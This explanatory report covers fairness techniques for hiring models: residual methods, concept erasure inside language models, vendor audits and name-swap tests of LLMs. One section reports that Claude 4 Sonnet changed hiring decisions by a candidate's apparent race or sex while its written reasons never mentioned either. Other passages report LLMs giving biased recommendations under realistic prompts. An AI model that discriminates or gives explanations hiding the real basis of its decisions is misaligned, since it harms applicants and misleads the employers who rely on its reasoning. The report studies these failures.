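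Burke doesn't give the calculation, but two of the same researchers described one way to do it in an earlier paper. In *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, Komiyama and Shimao (2017) first use the protected attribute to predict each of the other features. They then replace each feature with its residual, the part the prediction didn't explain, and train the model on the residuals.

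In the career-gap example, a gap counts as 1 and no gap as 0, so the average is 0.4 for women and 0.1 for men. Subtracting these averages gives a woman with a gap 0.6 and a woman without one −0.4. The values for men are 0.9 and −0.1. Both groups now average zero. Here is how this compares with the other treatments of sex in the example:

| Treatment of sex | Penalty for a gap, within each sex | Women's average score minus men's |
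|---|---|---|
| Kept in the model | 0.1 | −0.53 |
| Deleted before training | 0.3 | −0.09 |
| Train then mask | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| Residuals | 0.1 | 0 |

Train then mask leaves a difference of 0.03 because gaps really lower scores and women have more of them. The residual method removes that difference too, but it needs each applicant's sex and treats otherwise identical applicants differently. A gap puts a man's score 0.09 below the overall average and a woman's 0.06 below it.

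The residuals also reveal everyone's sex, because only women have the values 0.6 and −0.4 and only men have 0.9 and −0.1. A linear model can't use this because it applies one coefficient to the whole column, but a decision tree could separate the four values. Komiyama and Shimao designed the method for linear models and found that it worked less well with others. On Adult, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.83 with a linear classifier, 0.72 with logistic regression, and much lower with more flexible models.

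Three of the methods have published results on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. The ratios for the first two follow from the selection counts or rates in the papers:

| Method | Accuracy, before and after | Women's selection rate ÷ men's, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Train then mask (Ghili and colleagues) | 82.5% → 82.3% | 0.31 → 0.51 |
| Adversary with the true label (Zhang and colleagues) | 86.0% → 84.5% | 0.32 → 0.54 |
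| Residuals (Komiyama and Shimao) | 84% → 82% | 0.30 → 0.83 |

The researchers prepared the data differently, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The ratios differ much more, mostly because the methods have different aims. Only the residual method aims to equalise selection rates, and no other method passes the four-fifths test. In Zhang and colleagues' test data, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, so a model that classified everyone correctly would fail that test, and one that equalises the rates has to make mistakes.

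Removing all of a group's influence can reduce accuracy more than it did on Adult. When Komiyama and Shimao predicted crime rates in US communities, the adjustment raised the typical error from 0.14 to 0.18. Exempting two features, the share of divorced women and the share of recent immigrants, lowered the error to 0.15 but restored about half of the original difference in predictions between communities with larger and smaller Black populations. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) says that a closely related method also loses significant predictive power in achieving fairness. Later versions recover some accuracy by letting the protected attribute influence predictions to a limited degree, which the paper warns may be illegal in some places.

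### How applicants respond

A model can also change how people prepare for its decisions. Khern-am-nuai argues in Burke's article that if an algorithm accepts women with lower qualifications to equalise hiring rates, women will have less reason to gain further qualifications. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this problem in *Strategic best-response fairness framework for fair machine learning*. An algorithm trained on biased data passes if groups that start out identical and face the same rewards end up behaving the same way. The conference version, *Strategic Best Response Fairness in Fair Machine Learning* (2022), concluded that many existing algorithms designed to be fair fail this test.

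The reasoning depends on how much an applicant gains from making an effort. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, calculate this as the value of being accepted multiplied by the increase in the chance of acceptance. If a job is worth 100 to an applicant, and training raises the chance of getting it from 40% to 80%, the applicant will train if training costs less than 40. Training is worth only 10 if the cut-off is so low that the chance rises from 85% to 95%, or so high that it rises from 5% to 15%.

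Khern-am-nuai's warning applies to a group that already had a good chance of acceptance. If prejudice had put the job almost out of reach, lowering the cut-off would give people more reason to train. The argument also depends on applicants knowing roughly where the cut-off is, and it comes from mathematical models, not from observing applicants.

Komiyama and Shimao found that using the same cut-off for everyone, or equalising selection rates, can give one group less incentive to train than the other. Equalised odds gives both groups the same incentive, because trained people have the same chance of acceptance in either group, as do untrained people. In their test with real data, however, it produced the lowest combined welfare for the firm and the applicants. To equalise these chances, an employer also needs reliable records of who was qualified, which a prejudiced manager's ratings don't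 provide.

*Addressing Fairness in Machine Learning Predictions* describes a "Discriminant Removed Algorithm" that is meant to reduce differences in both predictions and behaviour without explicitly using the protected attribute. If it works as described, it would not treat identical applicants unequally, as the residual method does.

Applicants may also change the model's inputs without becoming better qualified, for example by rewording a résumé. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) shows that when applicants do this, a classifier trained to treat groups fairly can become less fair than an ordinary one, particularly if it is more selective. This often happened in the paper's tests of two fairness algorithms on standard data sets. A lender or employer that measures group differences only on past records could miss the problem, so it would need to measure them again once applicants have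 had time to adapt.

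## Erasing the protected attribute inside a trained language model

Concept erasure edits the numbers that a trained language model computes as it processes a résumé, without retraining the model. The aim is that a probe, a small classifier trained on these numbers, can no longer predict the applicant's race or sex.

### How an attribute becomes a direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. A list of 2,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 2,000 dimensions. An attribute such as sex often corresponds roughly to one direction in this space. Moving a point along that direction makes the representation more typical of texts about women and less typical of texts about men.

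To find the direction, an engineer collects texts that differ in the attribute, such as the same job applications with women's names and with men's names. The engineer runs them through the model, averages the representations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. If a tiny model's representations had only two numbers, averaging (2, 1) for women's names and (0, 0) for men's names, the direction would be (2, 1).

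A representation's projection is its position along a direction. To calculate it, the engineer scales the direction to length 1, multiplies each number in the scaled direction by the matching number in the representation, and adds the results.

### Removing the direction

An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), described in *Null It Out* (2020), finds directions with probes instead of averages. An engineer trains a linear probe, which predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The probe's weights define a direction, which the engineer removes from every representation. One round is seldom enough. In the two-number example, a probe might rely entirely on the first number because the second is noisier. After the engineer removes the first number, the second still averages 1 for women and 0 for men, so a new probe can use it. The engineer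 repeats the process until a new probe does no better than chance. If the attribute has two groups, each round removes one dimension.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) shows that removing the difference between the group averages takes only one round. In the example, removing the direction (2, 1) leaves only the combination "twice the second number minus the first", which averages 0 for both sexes. In tests on word representations, this single step hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, so it did less damage to other information. INLP scored better on one test of stereotyped word associations, but according to the paper, the extra rounds are unlikely to remove subtler forms of bias.

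*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", provides the theory behind this. It proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. The "if" direction follows from the loss that a probe is trained to minimise. The usual losses are convex, so giving everyone in a group that group's average score never increases the loss. If women and men have the same average representation, a linear probe gives both groups the same average score. A constant guess of that score for everyone therefore does at least as well as the probe.

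Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance that they move. For two groups, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where x is a representation, d is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. Every point moves along the line between the two averages, and it moves further the more strongly the representation indicates one sex. In the example, with equal numbers of women and men, the women's average moves from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5), and the men's average moves from (0, 0) to the same place.

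*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that, even against linear probes, the guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the edit. A properly trained linear probe must fail on those data, so an auditor learns nothing from its failure and has to test the edit on new people. If the attribute is related to the task, equalising the averages can also remove information that the task needs. In a deep network, later layers may be able to recover the attribute from whatever the edit leaves behind, so *LEACE* describes a procedure that edits every layer in turn.

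### Moving everyone to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a simpler edit on models that make hiring decisions. It is called an affine edit, and it gives every representation the same position along the chosen direction, halfway between the groups:

v′ = v − (p − b)u

Here v is the representation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, p is the projection of v onto u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. Suppose the projections average 3 for women and 1 for men, so b is 2. An applicant whose projection is 2.7 moves by −0.7, and one at 0.4 moves by +1.6. Both end up at 2, and the edit doesn't move them in any direction perpendicular to u.

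A cruder edit would set the projection to zero. Neither group is near zero in this example, so the later layers would receive a value that rarely occurs in normal use. In preliminary tests, zeroing the directions severely impaired Google's Gemma-3 models, but not Gemma-2 27B or Mistral Small 24B.

Karvonen and Marks found their directions using short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, written by a language model for an earlier study. They calculated one direction for race and one for sex at each layer, then applied the edit to every token at every layer. An engineer using this method never needs to know the race or sex of a real applicant, which is a considerable advantage over distribution repair and the residual method, since both need each applicant's group. But the engineer needs access to the model's internal numbers, so an employer that reaches a model only through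 a vendor's website or programming interface would have to ask the vendor to make the edit.

The affine edit lacks LEACE's guarantee, so the case for it depends on its measured performance. Before scaling each direction to length 1, Karvonen and Marks divided the difference between the groups' averages for each number by that number's standard deviation, which reduced the damage to Gemma-3's general ability. The resulting direction no longer points exactly from one group's average to the other's, so the averages can still differ in other directions after the edit.

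### What the edit did to hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks started with 111 real résumés from people in information technology and made versions that differed only in name and pronouns. They measured bias as the difference between groups in the percentage of résumés a model recommended for interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. They averaged the results over the four instructions.

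In a simple setting, these instructions kept the gaps under 2 percentage points for all four open models in the study. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, although the prompt still included the instructions against bias. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

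When these gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, though audits have not found this direction in every generation of models. Meta's careers page includes passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds, so the researchers deleted them, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models to write out their reasoning first, but it returned when they added the instruction to be selective. An employer would have trouble predicting these results from a test with a simpler prompt.

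The researchers could apply the affine edit only to the four open models, since they had no access to the internals of the commercial ones. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1 point.

To test colleges as a proxy for race, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The line named either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) to signal a Black candidate, or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory) to signal a white candidate. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference too, even though nobody had used colleges to find the direction for race. Redaction works only on proxies that someone has thought to redact, but if a model converts different proxies into the same internal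 signal, one edit can deal with many of them, including some that nobody has identified.

A college signals prestige, region and academic focus as well as race, as the researchers acknowledge. Their best evidence that race caused the gap is that a direction built from names reduced it. This is fairly persuasive, but they tested only four colleges and one kind of cue. They also considered only Black and white candidates and only two sexes, and their prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions.

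The table shows two downsides of the edit. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. The interview rates are for the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Interview rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

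The models lose 0.1 to 3.7 points of general ability, a small loss for three of them. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the rise of 13.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by raising the lower group would add 6 points to the average, and doing the same for sex would add another 6 at most. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient in general. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate changed by more than 1.8 points. An employer could compensate by adjusting the model's threshold, but would first have to check how the edit had changed its own interview rates.

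All four models date from 2025 or earlier and are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for the models employers now use.

### Written reasons that never mention race or sex

Many hiring tools give a reason for each recommendation, but those reasons can fail to reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested an unedited Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. They found 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed the decision. None of the written reasoning for these decisions mentioned either attribute.

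In one pair, the model recommended a candidate named Tamika Williams and rejected a candidate named Todd Baker with the same résumé. Its reasons for accepting her included 20 years of experience, and it treated the résumé's formatting and her government background as minor concerns. Its reasons for rejecting him included the outdated format and the government background. Each explanation is plausible by itself, so a reader would have to see both to notice that the model had treated the same facts differently.

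In settings where the interview rates showed significant bias, the researchers also searched the explanations of three other commercial models and had GPT-4o review them. They again found no mention of race or sex. Reading explanations is therefore a poor test of proxy use, and it is much better to change the cue and compare the decisions.

### An edit that didn't transfer

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had reached a more discouraging result with smaller models. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, they gave Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B fictional university and job applications with names that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma admitted 62% of the white applicants and about 50% of the equally qualified Black applicants.

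They measured bias by giving the model the same qualifications with names from all four groups. Their score runs from 0 (the decisions never depend on the group) to 50 (the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two). Gemma started at 13.5 for admissions. Telling it not to discriminate raised the score to 19.6. Some other instructions made it reject everyone, which lowers the score to 0 but makes the decisions useless.

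Nguyen and Tan then looked for a set of directions that together encode race. Their algorithm takes the representations of two applicants and swaps the part that lies in the candidate directions. If those directions encode race, the model should make the same decision as it would if the applicants had swapped names. The algorithm adjusts the directions until this happens as often as possible. For Gemma, the directions it found spanned 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and the decisions matched about 85% of the time.

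Replacing this part of each representation with the average over all races reduced Gemma's score by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Deleting it reduced the admissions score further, but made the model reject every job applicant. Karvonen and Marks got a similar result when they zeroed their directions in Gemma-3. These results suggest that an edit should replace the attribute with a typical value instead of removing it.

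The researchers next took the directions for race in admissions and used them in other settings:

- **Hiring instead of admissions.** The bias score fell from 7.3 to 2.7. But removing 500 random dimensions also reduced it, to 4.0, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with race.
- **A bulleted list instead of a paragraph.** The score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but only because the model now rejected nearly everyone. Its acceptance rate dropped from 41% to under 4%.
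- **Race stated outright.** The score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the whole representation, with no attempt to isolate race, did about as well.

The edits transferred even less well in LLaMA. Presenting the same facts as a list makes little difference to a person, and an employer's prompts will vary far more than that.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and took their directions from synthetic scenarios partly to test whether an edit could transfer to real résumés, which theirs did. They used larger models and a single direction for each attribute, averaged over many kinds of text and applied at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan fitted 500 dimensions to one prompt template and edited one layer. Fitting so many dimensions to such narrow data could easily pick up quirks of the template, but no experiment has isolated the reason for the difference. Anyone using such an edit should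 measure the gaps again on their own prompts and check the acceptance rate as well as the bias score.

### Why equal averages don't hide everything

The coin-toss example from the first section shows that linear methods can miss a protected attribute. Its two columns are the coin value and whether that value differs from the person's sex, coded as 1 for women and 0 for men. If these columns are the representation, women are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), while men are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE leaves the data unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone the same score, but a decision tree identifies everyone's sex correctly because it can check one column and then the other.

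Real representations contain patterns of this kind, and a neural network can use them. Hiding an attribute from a nonlinear probe therefore requires matching more than the averages.

The biographies in the previous section come from Bias in Bios, a data set that De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in 2019 and that researchers often use to compare methods. It consists of short texts from the web, each labelled with the person's sex and one of 28 occupations. The commonly used version has 399,423 biographies, of which about 54% are of men and roughly 30% are of professors. Predicting occupations while hiding sex is a rough stand-in for matching candidates to jobs. Before any erasure, a nonlinear probe can identify sex 99.4% of the time from the representations of BERT, an older language model.

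### Matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, a method from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, looks for a projection that gives women and men the same distribution of representations. It measures the difference between the distributions as

(average similarity of two women) + (average similarity of two men) − 2 × (average similarity of a woman and a man)

In the coin-toss example, suppose two people have a similarity of 1 if their representations are identical and 0 otherwise. Two randomly chosen women match half the time, as do two men, but a woman never matches a man. The difference is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0 = 1. If the projection drops the second column, a woman and a man also match half the time, and the difference falls to 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The representation still contains the result of the coin toss but no longer reveals anyone's sex.

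LEOPARD uses a more gradual measure of similarity and searches for the projection by gradient descent. The best version applies LEACE first. Because the projection discards dimensions, it can't be reversed, unlike the corrections made by Sharma's feature adjuster. The engineer chooses how many dimensions to keep. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a probe identified sex correctly 55.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always guessing "man". Accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, the probe's accuracy dropped to 54.1%, but accuracy on occupations also fell.

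The method can only delete directions, so it works less well when an attribute is spread across many of them in a complicated way. On a set of tweets labelled by dialect, it kept only 15 dimensions, yet race could still be predicted with 57% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Two older methods that transform the data nonlinearly did better on these tweets.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually. Each round of their method has two steps:

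1. A small neural network transforms the representations to reduce their HSIC with the protected attribute (the measure of dependence from the previous section), while keeping a high HSIC with the original representations. If labels for the main task are available, it also keeps a high HSIC with those.
2. A second transformation makes the useful information more prominent, subject to the constraint that it must not bring the attribute back into view. The result goes into the next round.

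Akbari and colleagues argue that pursuing both goals in one step would probably give a poor solution. Working in rounds also lets them measure how much useful information is lost with each further reduction in leakage. With their method, probes performed close to chance on all three data sets. With the best earlier methods they tested, which didn't include LEOPARD, probes could still recover sex or race at 8 to 14 points above chance.

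Such figures depend heavily on who does the probing. Akbari and colleagues could still recover sex at least 8 points above chance on Bias in Bios after applying KRaM, one of those earlier methods, while Saillenfest and Lemberger recovered it only about 3 points above chance. The two groups may have set up KRaM differently, but the choice of probe also matters, because a weak probe makes any method look good. Akbari and colleagues tried several kinds of nonlinear probe and reported the most successful.

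The accuracy lost through erasure also varied between language models. With representations from BERT or GPT-2, completely hiding sex caused a large drop in accuracy at predicting occupations. With a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, and with occupation labels available during erasure, the loss was mild. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model links sex and occupation in its representations, and not necessarily a link in the real world. Skewed data made the trade-off worse. In one test, they made most of the happy tweets African American English and most of the sad ones standard English. The more lopsided the mix, the more accuracy on sentiment they lost by hiding race.

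### How close the newest method comes

The encoder and decoder that Simai and colleagues published in October 2026, described in the previous section, keep much more information about occupations than earlier methods do. The researchers credit the reconstruction step. The table gives results for BERT, with approximate values for the last three rows:

| Method | Sex identified | Occupation identified |
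|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | 56% | 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | 56% | 74% |

The LEOPARD figures come from smaller probes, so they may understate how much information remained. Simai and colleagues ran the comparison in the last three rows themselves, training each method five times and reporting the run with the best trade-off. An engineer who trains the system once might get somewhat worse results.

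They also tried to recover sex from their representations with three other kinds of probe. These were right between 54.3% and 56.8% of the time, within about 3 points of the 53.7% that always guessing "man" would score. Accuracy on occupations was between 73% and 75%. This is a large improvement on adversarial training, which left much of the information about age and gender in Elazar and Goldberg's representations of tweets.

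Some information about the attribute probably remains. On two sets of tweets, Simai and colleagues tested directly whether the cleaned representations were statistically independent of race. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence. With samples of 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from one data set and 10 of 20 from the other. A company that processes millions of applications has far more data, and a large model trained on them might learn to use the remaining information.

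These nonlinear methods are also harder to use inside a model that writes text or answers questions. In the biography tests, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the cleaned representations. The later layers of a language model, however, need representations in their original form. When Simai and colleagues converted the cleaned representations back and used them to generate text, small conversion errors built up from token to token. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807, which made the output unusable. A larger encoder reduced it to 10.9. The nonlinear methods therefore suit an employer that uses a language model to encode résumés for a separate scoring model. Despite its weaker theory, the affine edit is more practical for an employer that asks a chatbot whether to interview someone.

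Classifiers can produce unequal results even when sex is hard to detect in the representation they use. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained occupation classifiers on their edited biographies and compared how often the classifiers recognised women and men who had the same occupation. Before erasure, the typical gap was 15.6 percentage points. Keeping 350 dimensions reduced it to 10.4 points but lowered overall accuracy by about 7 points. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced the gap to 8.2 points, although a probe could then barely distinguish women from men.

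## Hiring: what screening tools do and what audits find

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software to score job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. The team created 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the software did not treat women and men alike when scoring applicants for technical jobs. Dastin (2018) reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

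Amazon's engineers made the software neutral to these terms but couldn't be sure that this had solved the problem. The models recognised about 50,000 terms, any of which could act as a proxy for sex, alone or in combination. The software also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés but which few people would think to list as gendered words. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the software often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

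### How vendors adjust their models

Many employers buy screening tools from specialist vendors. These vendors usually look for bias in a tool's results rather than try to list every suspicious input. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 vendors. Fifteen mentioned bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own tests, and only three named the four-fifths rule. Several described the same cycle of building a model, comparing pass rates between groups, changing the model and testing it again. The vendors may have done more than their websites described.

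The best account of this cycle concerns pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined its source code in 2020. The company paid for the audit and some of its employees are co-authors, but the outside researchers designed the tests and wrote up the results. The procedure works as follows:

1. The employer chooses 50–100 of its best performers in the job, and they play 12 games.
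2. pymetrics selects a comparison group from its database of earlier players to represent likely applicants.
3. A learning algorithm finds what distinguishes the best performers from the comparison group, using 64 features of how people played.
4. pymetrics runs the model on a separate test group, typically of more than 10,000 earlier players who have stated their race and sex, with each protected group equally represented.
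5. If the model fails the four-fifths test, a data scientist searches for a different set of features, retrains the model and repeats the test. The aim is to find the most predictive model that passes.
6. If no model passes, pymetrics may ask the employer to reconsider how it chose its best performers. Otherwise it abandons the model.

The company uses race and sex only to test models and choose between them. The finished model never receives a person's race or sex so, unlike distribution repair or the residual method, it treats two people the same if they play identically.

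HireVue's *AI Ethical Principles* describes a similar cycle for models that assess what applicants say in interviews: audit the model, remove features that may cause biased results, retrain and retest. The company has since introduced a method designed for both accuracy and small group differences, much like the training penalties described earlier. HireVue's *Breaking new ground in bias mitigation* claims that the method uses 16,000 features and does not compromise the quality of assessments. Its *AI Short Form Explainability Statement* (2026) claims that the company can detect and avoid or mitigate bias "with great accuracy". Outsiders would need the company's data to check these claims.

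### How this differs from a test for proxies

The four-fifths test measures a model's effect, not the proxy capacity of its inputs. Suppose the employer in the career-gap example now rejects only people with gaps of more than two years, and 120 of the 500 women and 40 of the 500 men have one. The pass rates become 76% for women and 92% for men, a ratio of 0.83, so the rule passes the test. But the rule still relies entirely on a proxy for sex, since women are three-quarters of the people with long gaps.

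Raghavan and colleagues found that HireVue and pymetrics removed, or gave less weight to, features that were highly correlated with the protected attribute. The companies did this only after finding adverse impact, so a model could keep such a proxy if the groups' pass rates were close enough.

In the pymetrics audit, 19 or 30 of the 64 game features, depending on the statistical test, had significantly different distributions for women and men. These features may have been weak proxies, since even a slight difference can be significant in a large sample. The model still met the four-fifths rule, even with cut-offs that only the top 20% of players would pass.

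The vendors' approach can catch complex proxies that checking features separately might miss. If such a proxy widens the difference in pass rates, the four-fifths test will detect the result even if nobody can identify the combination of features responsible. The remedy, deleting features, is cruder because it can make the model rank people less accurately within each group. In theory, ranking applicants only against others in their own group would equalise pass rates without this loss. The US Employment Service once reported scores for a general aptitude test in this way, but Congress prohibited the practice in 1991.

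### What the audit of pymetrics checked

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics' code implemented the four-fifths test correctly. They also tried to defeat it by supplying manipulated data about an employer's best performers, as a dishonest client might, but couldn't produce a biased model that the code failed to flag. Human error was a greater risk, because the system let a data scientist release a model without testing it. To prevent this, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

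The company therefore passed the audit, but its scope was narrow. By agreement, the audit did not evaluate the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. It also did not cover whether the games predict job performance or how the models treated real applicants after release. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues from early audits of hiring tools that auditing alone will not produce accountability.

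### Adverse impact on real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later examined results for real applicants. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company supplied the data but had no power to edit or veto the research. On average, its models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The study counted the rest as rejected because employers seldom consider them further.

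They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's pass rate failed the four-fifths test and the difference was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among statistically significant results to 5%.

| Group | Pass rate, all positions | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
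|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.32% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.62% |

Across all positions combined, every group comfortably met the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics' own researchers had previously reported. But the models had adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883. The 82 positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and the 47 received 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had passed both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these positions, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

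Combining results across jobs can hide such differences. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. The model for the first job passes 40 Black and 60 white applicants, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The model for the second job passes 60 Black and 50 white applicants. The combined pass rates are 50% for Black applicants and 55% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.91, which is above the threshold. US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors do the same.

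The researchers could count only applicants who had stated their race, about 40% of the total, and they left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. They expect that this led them to underestimate total adverse impact. The percentages could still be too high or too low if applicants who state their race perform differently from those who don't.

### Why a check before release can miss a position

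pymetrics' policy was to adjust every model until it passed and never to release one that failed. Bommasani and colleagues describe this only as the company's aim, though they note that the earlier auditors' inspection of seven models supported it. Most of the models in their data had therefore probably passed a four-fifths test, but nobody has confirmed this for the ones that later showed adverse impact. Some may have had unusual tests, since one of the seven clients in the audit had asked for extensive changes to the testing process.

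Wilson and colleagues had already pointed out a likely reason the check failed, though Bommasani and colleagues do not investigate the cause. The people in the test group had applied for other jobs, often at other companies, and had chosen to state their race and sex. pymetrics matched them to the new job by language, device type and occasionally region, but they could still differ from the people who eventually applied.

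Suppose a model passes 60% of people who react quickly in a game and 30% of those who react slowly. In the test group, half of the Black players and half of the white players are quick, so 45% of each group pass and the ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 1. But among the applicants for a particular job, 80% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants are quick. Now 54% of the white applicants and 39% of the Black applicants pass, a ratio of 0.72. The model hasn't changed, but reaction speed has become a proxy for race among these applicants. Tschantz makes the same point with a feature that doesn't predict a protected characteristic across Georgia but strongly predicts it in Atlanta.

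Searching for the most predictive model may add to the problem. A model with a ratio of 0.81 passes, but even a small difference between the test group and the applicants can push the ratio below 0.8.

A vendor can try to remedy this by testing the model again on real applicants. The vendor pymetrics said it did so and replaced any model that failed. But detecting a difference in pass rates between groups takes enough applicants whose race and sex are known, and by then the model has already rejected many of them. With 100 applicants in each group and pass rates of 54% and 39%, the difference would only just be statistically significant.

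Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' abilities or of how well the models predicted job performance, so they couldn't tell whether the games measured something the jobs required or served as a proxy for race. Their results are strong evidence of unequal outcomes, but not of proxy use.

### When many employers use the same vendor

An applicant who does badly in the games may be screened out at several companies, because pymetrics kept people's results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. In 42 cases, different employers also shared a model. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants needed to apply for 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent.

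For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections by different companies overlapped about as much as they would by chance. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured calls from employers, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the contrast suggests that a proxy in one vendor's models could harm applicants more than the same prejudice at a single employer, because they can't escape it by applying elsewhere.

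### Swapping the names on résumés

Researchers need a vendor's cooperation to study its models, but anyone can test a public language model. The usual method is to give it two identical résumés with different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex, which made 24,024 pairs per model. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

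The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned a yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in the experiment with fictitious applications to large companies. Of the 13 later models, four showed no significant gap and nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

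The results for sex followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training first overshot and then improved. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

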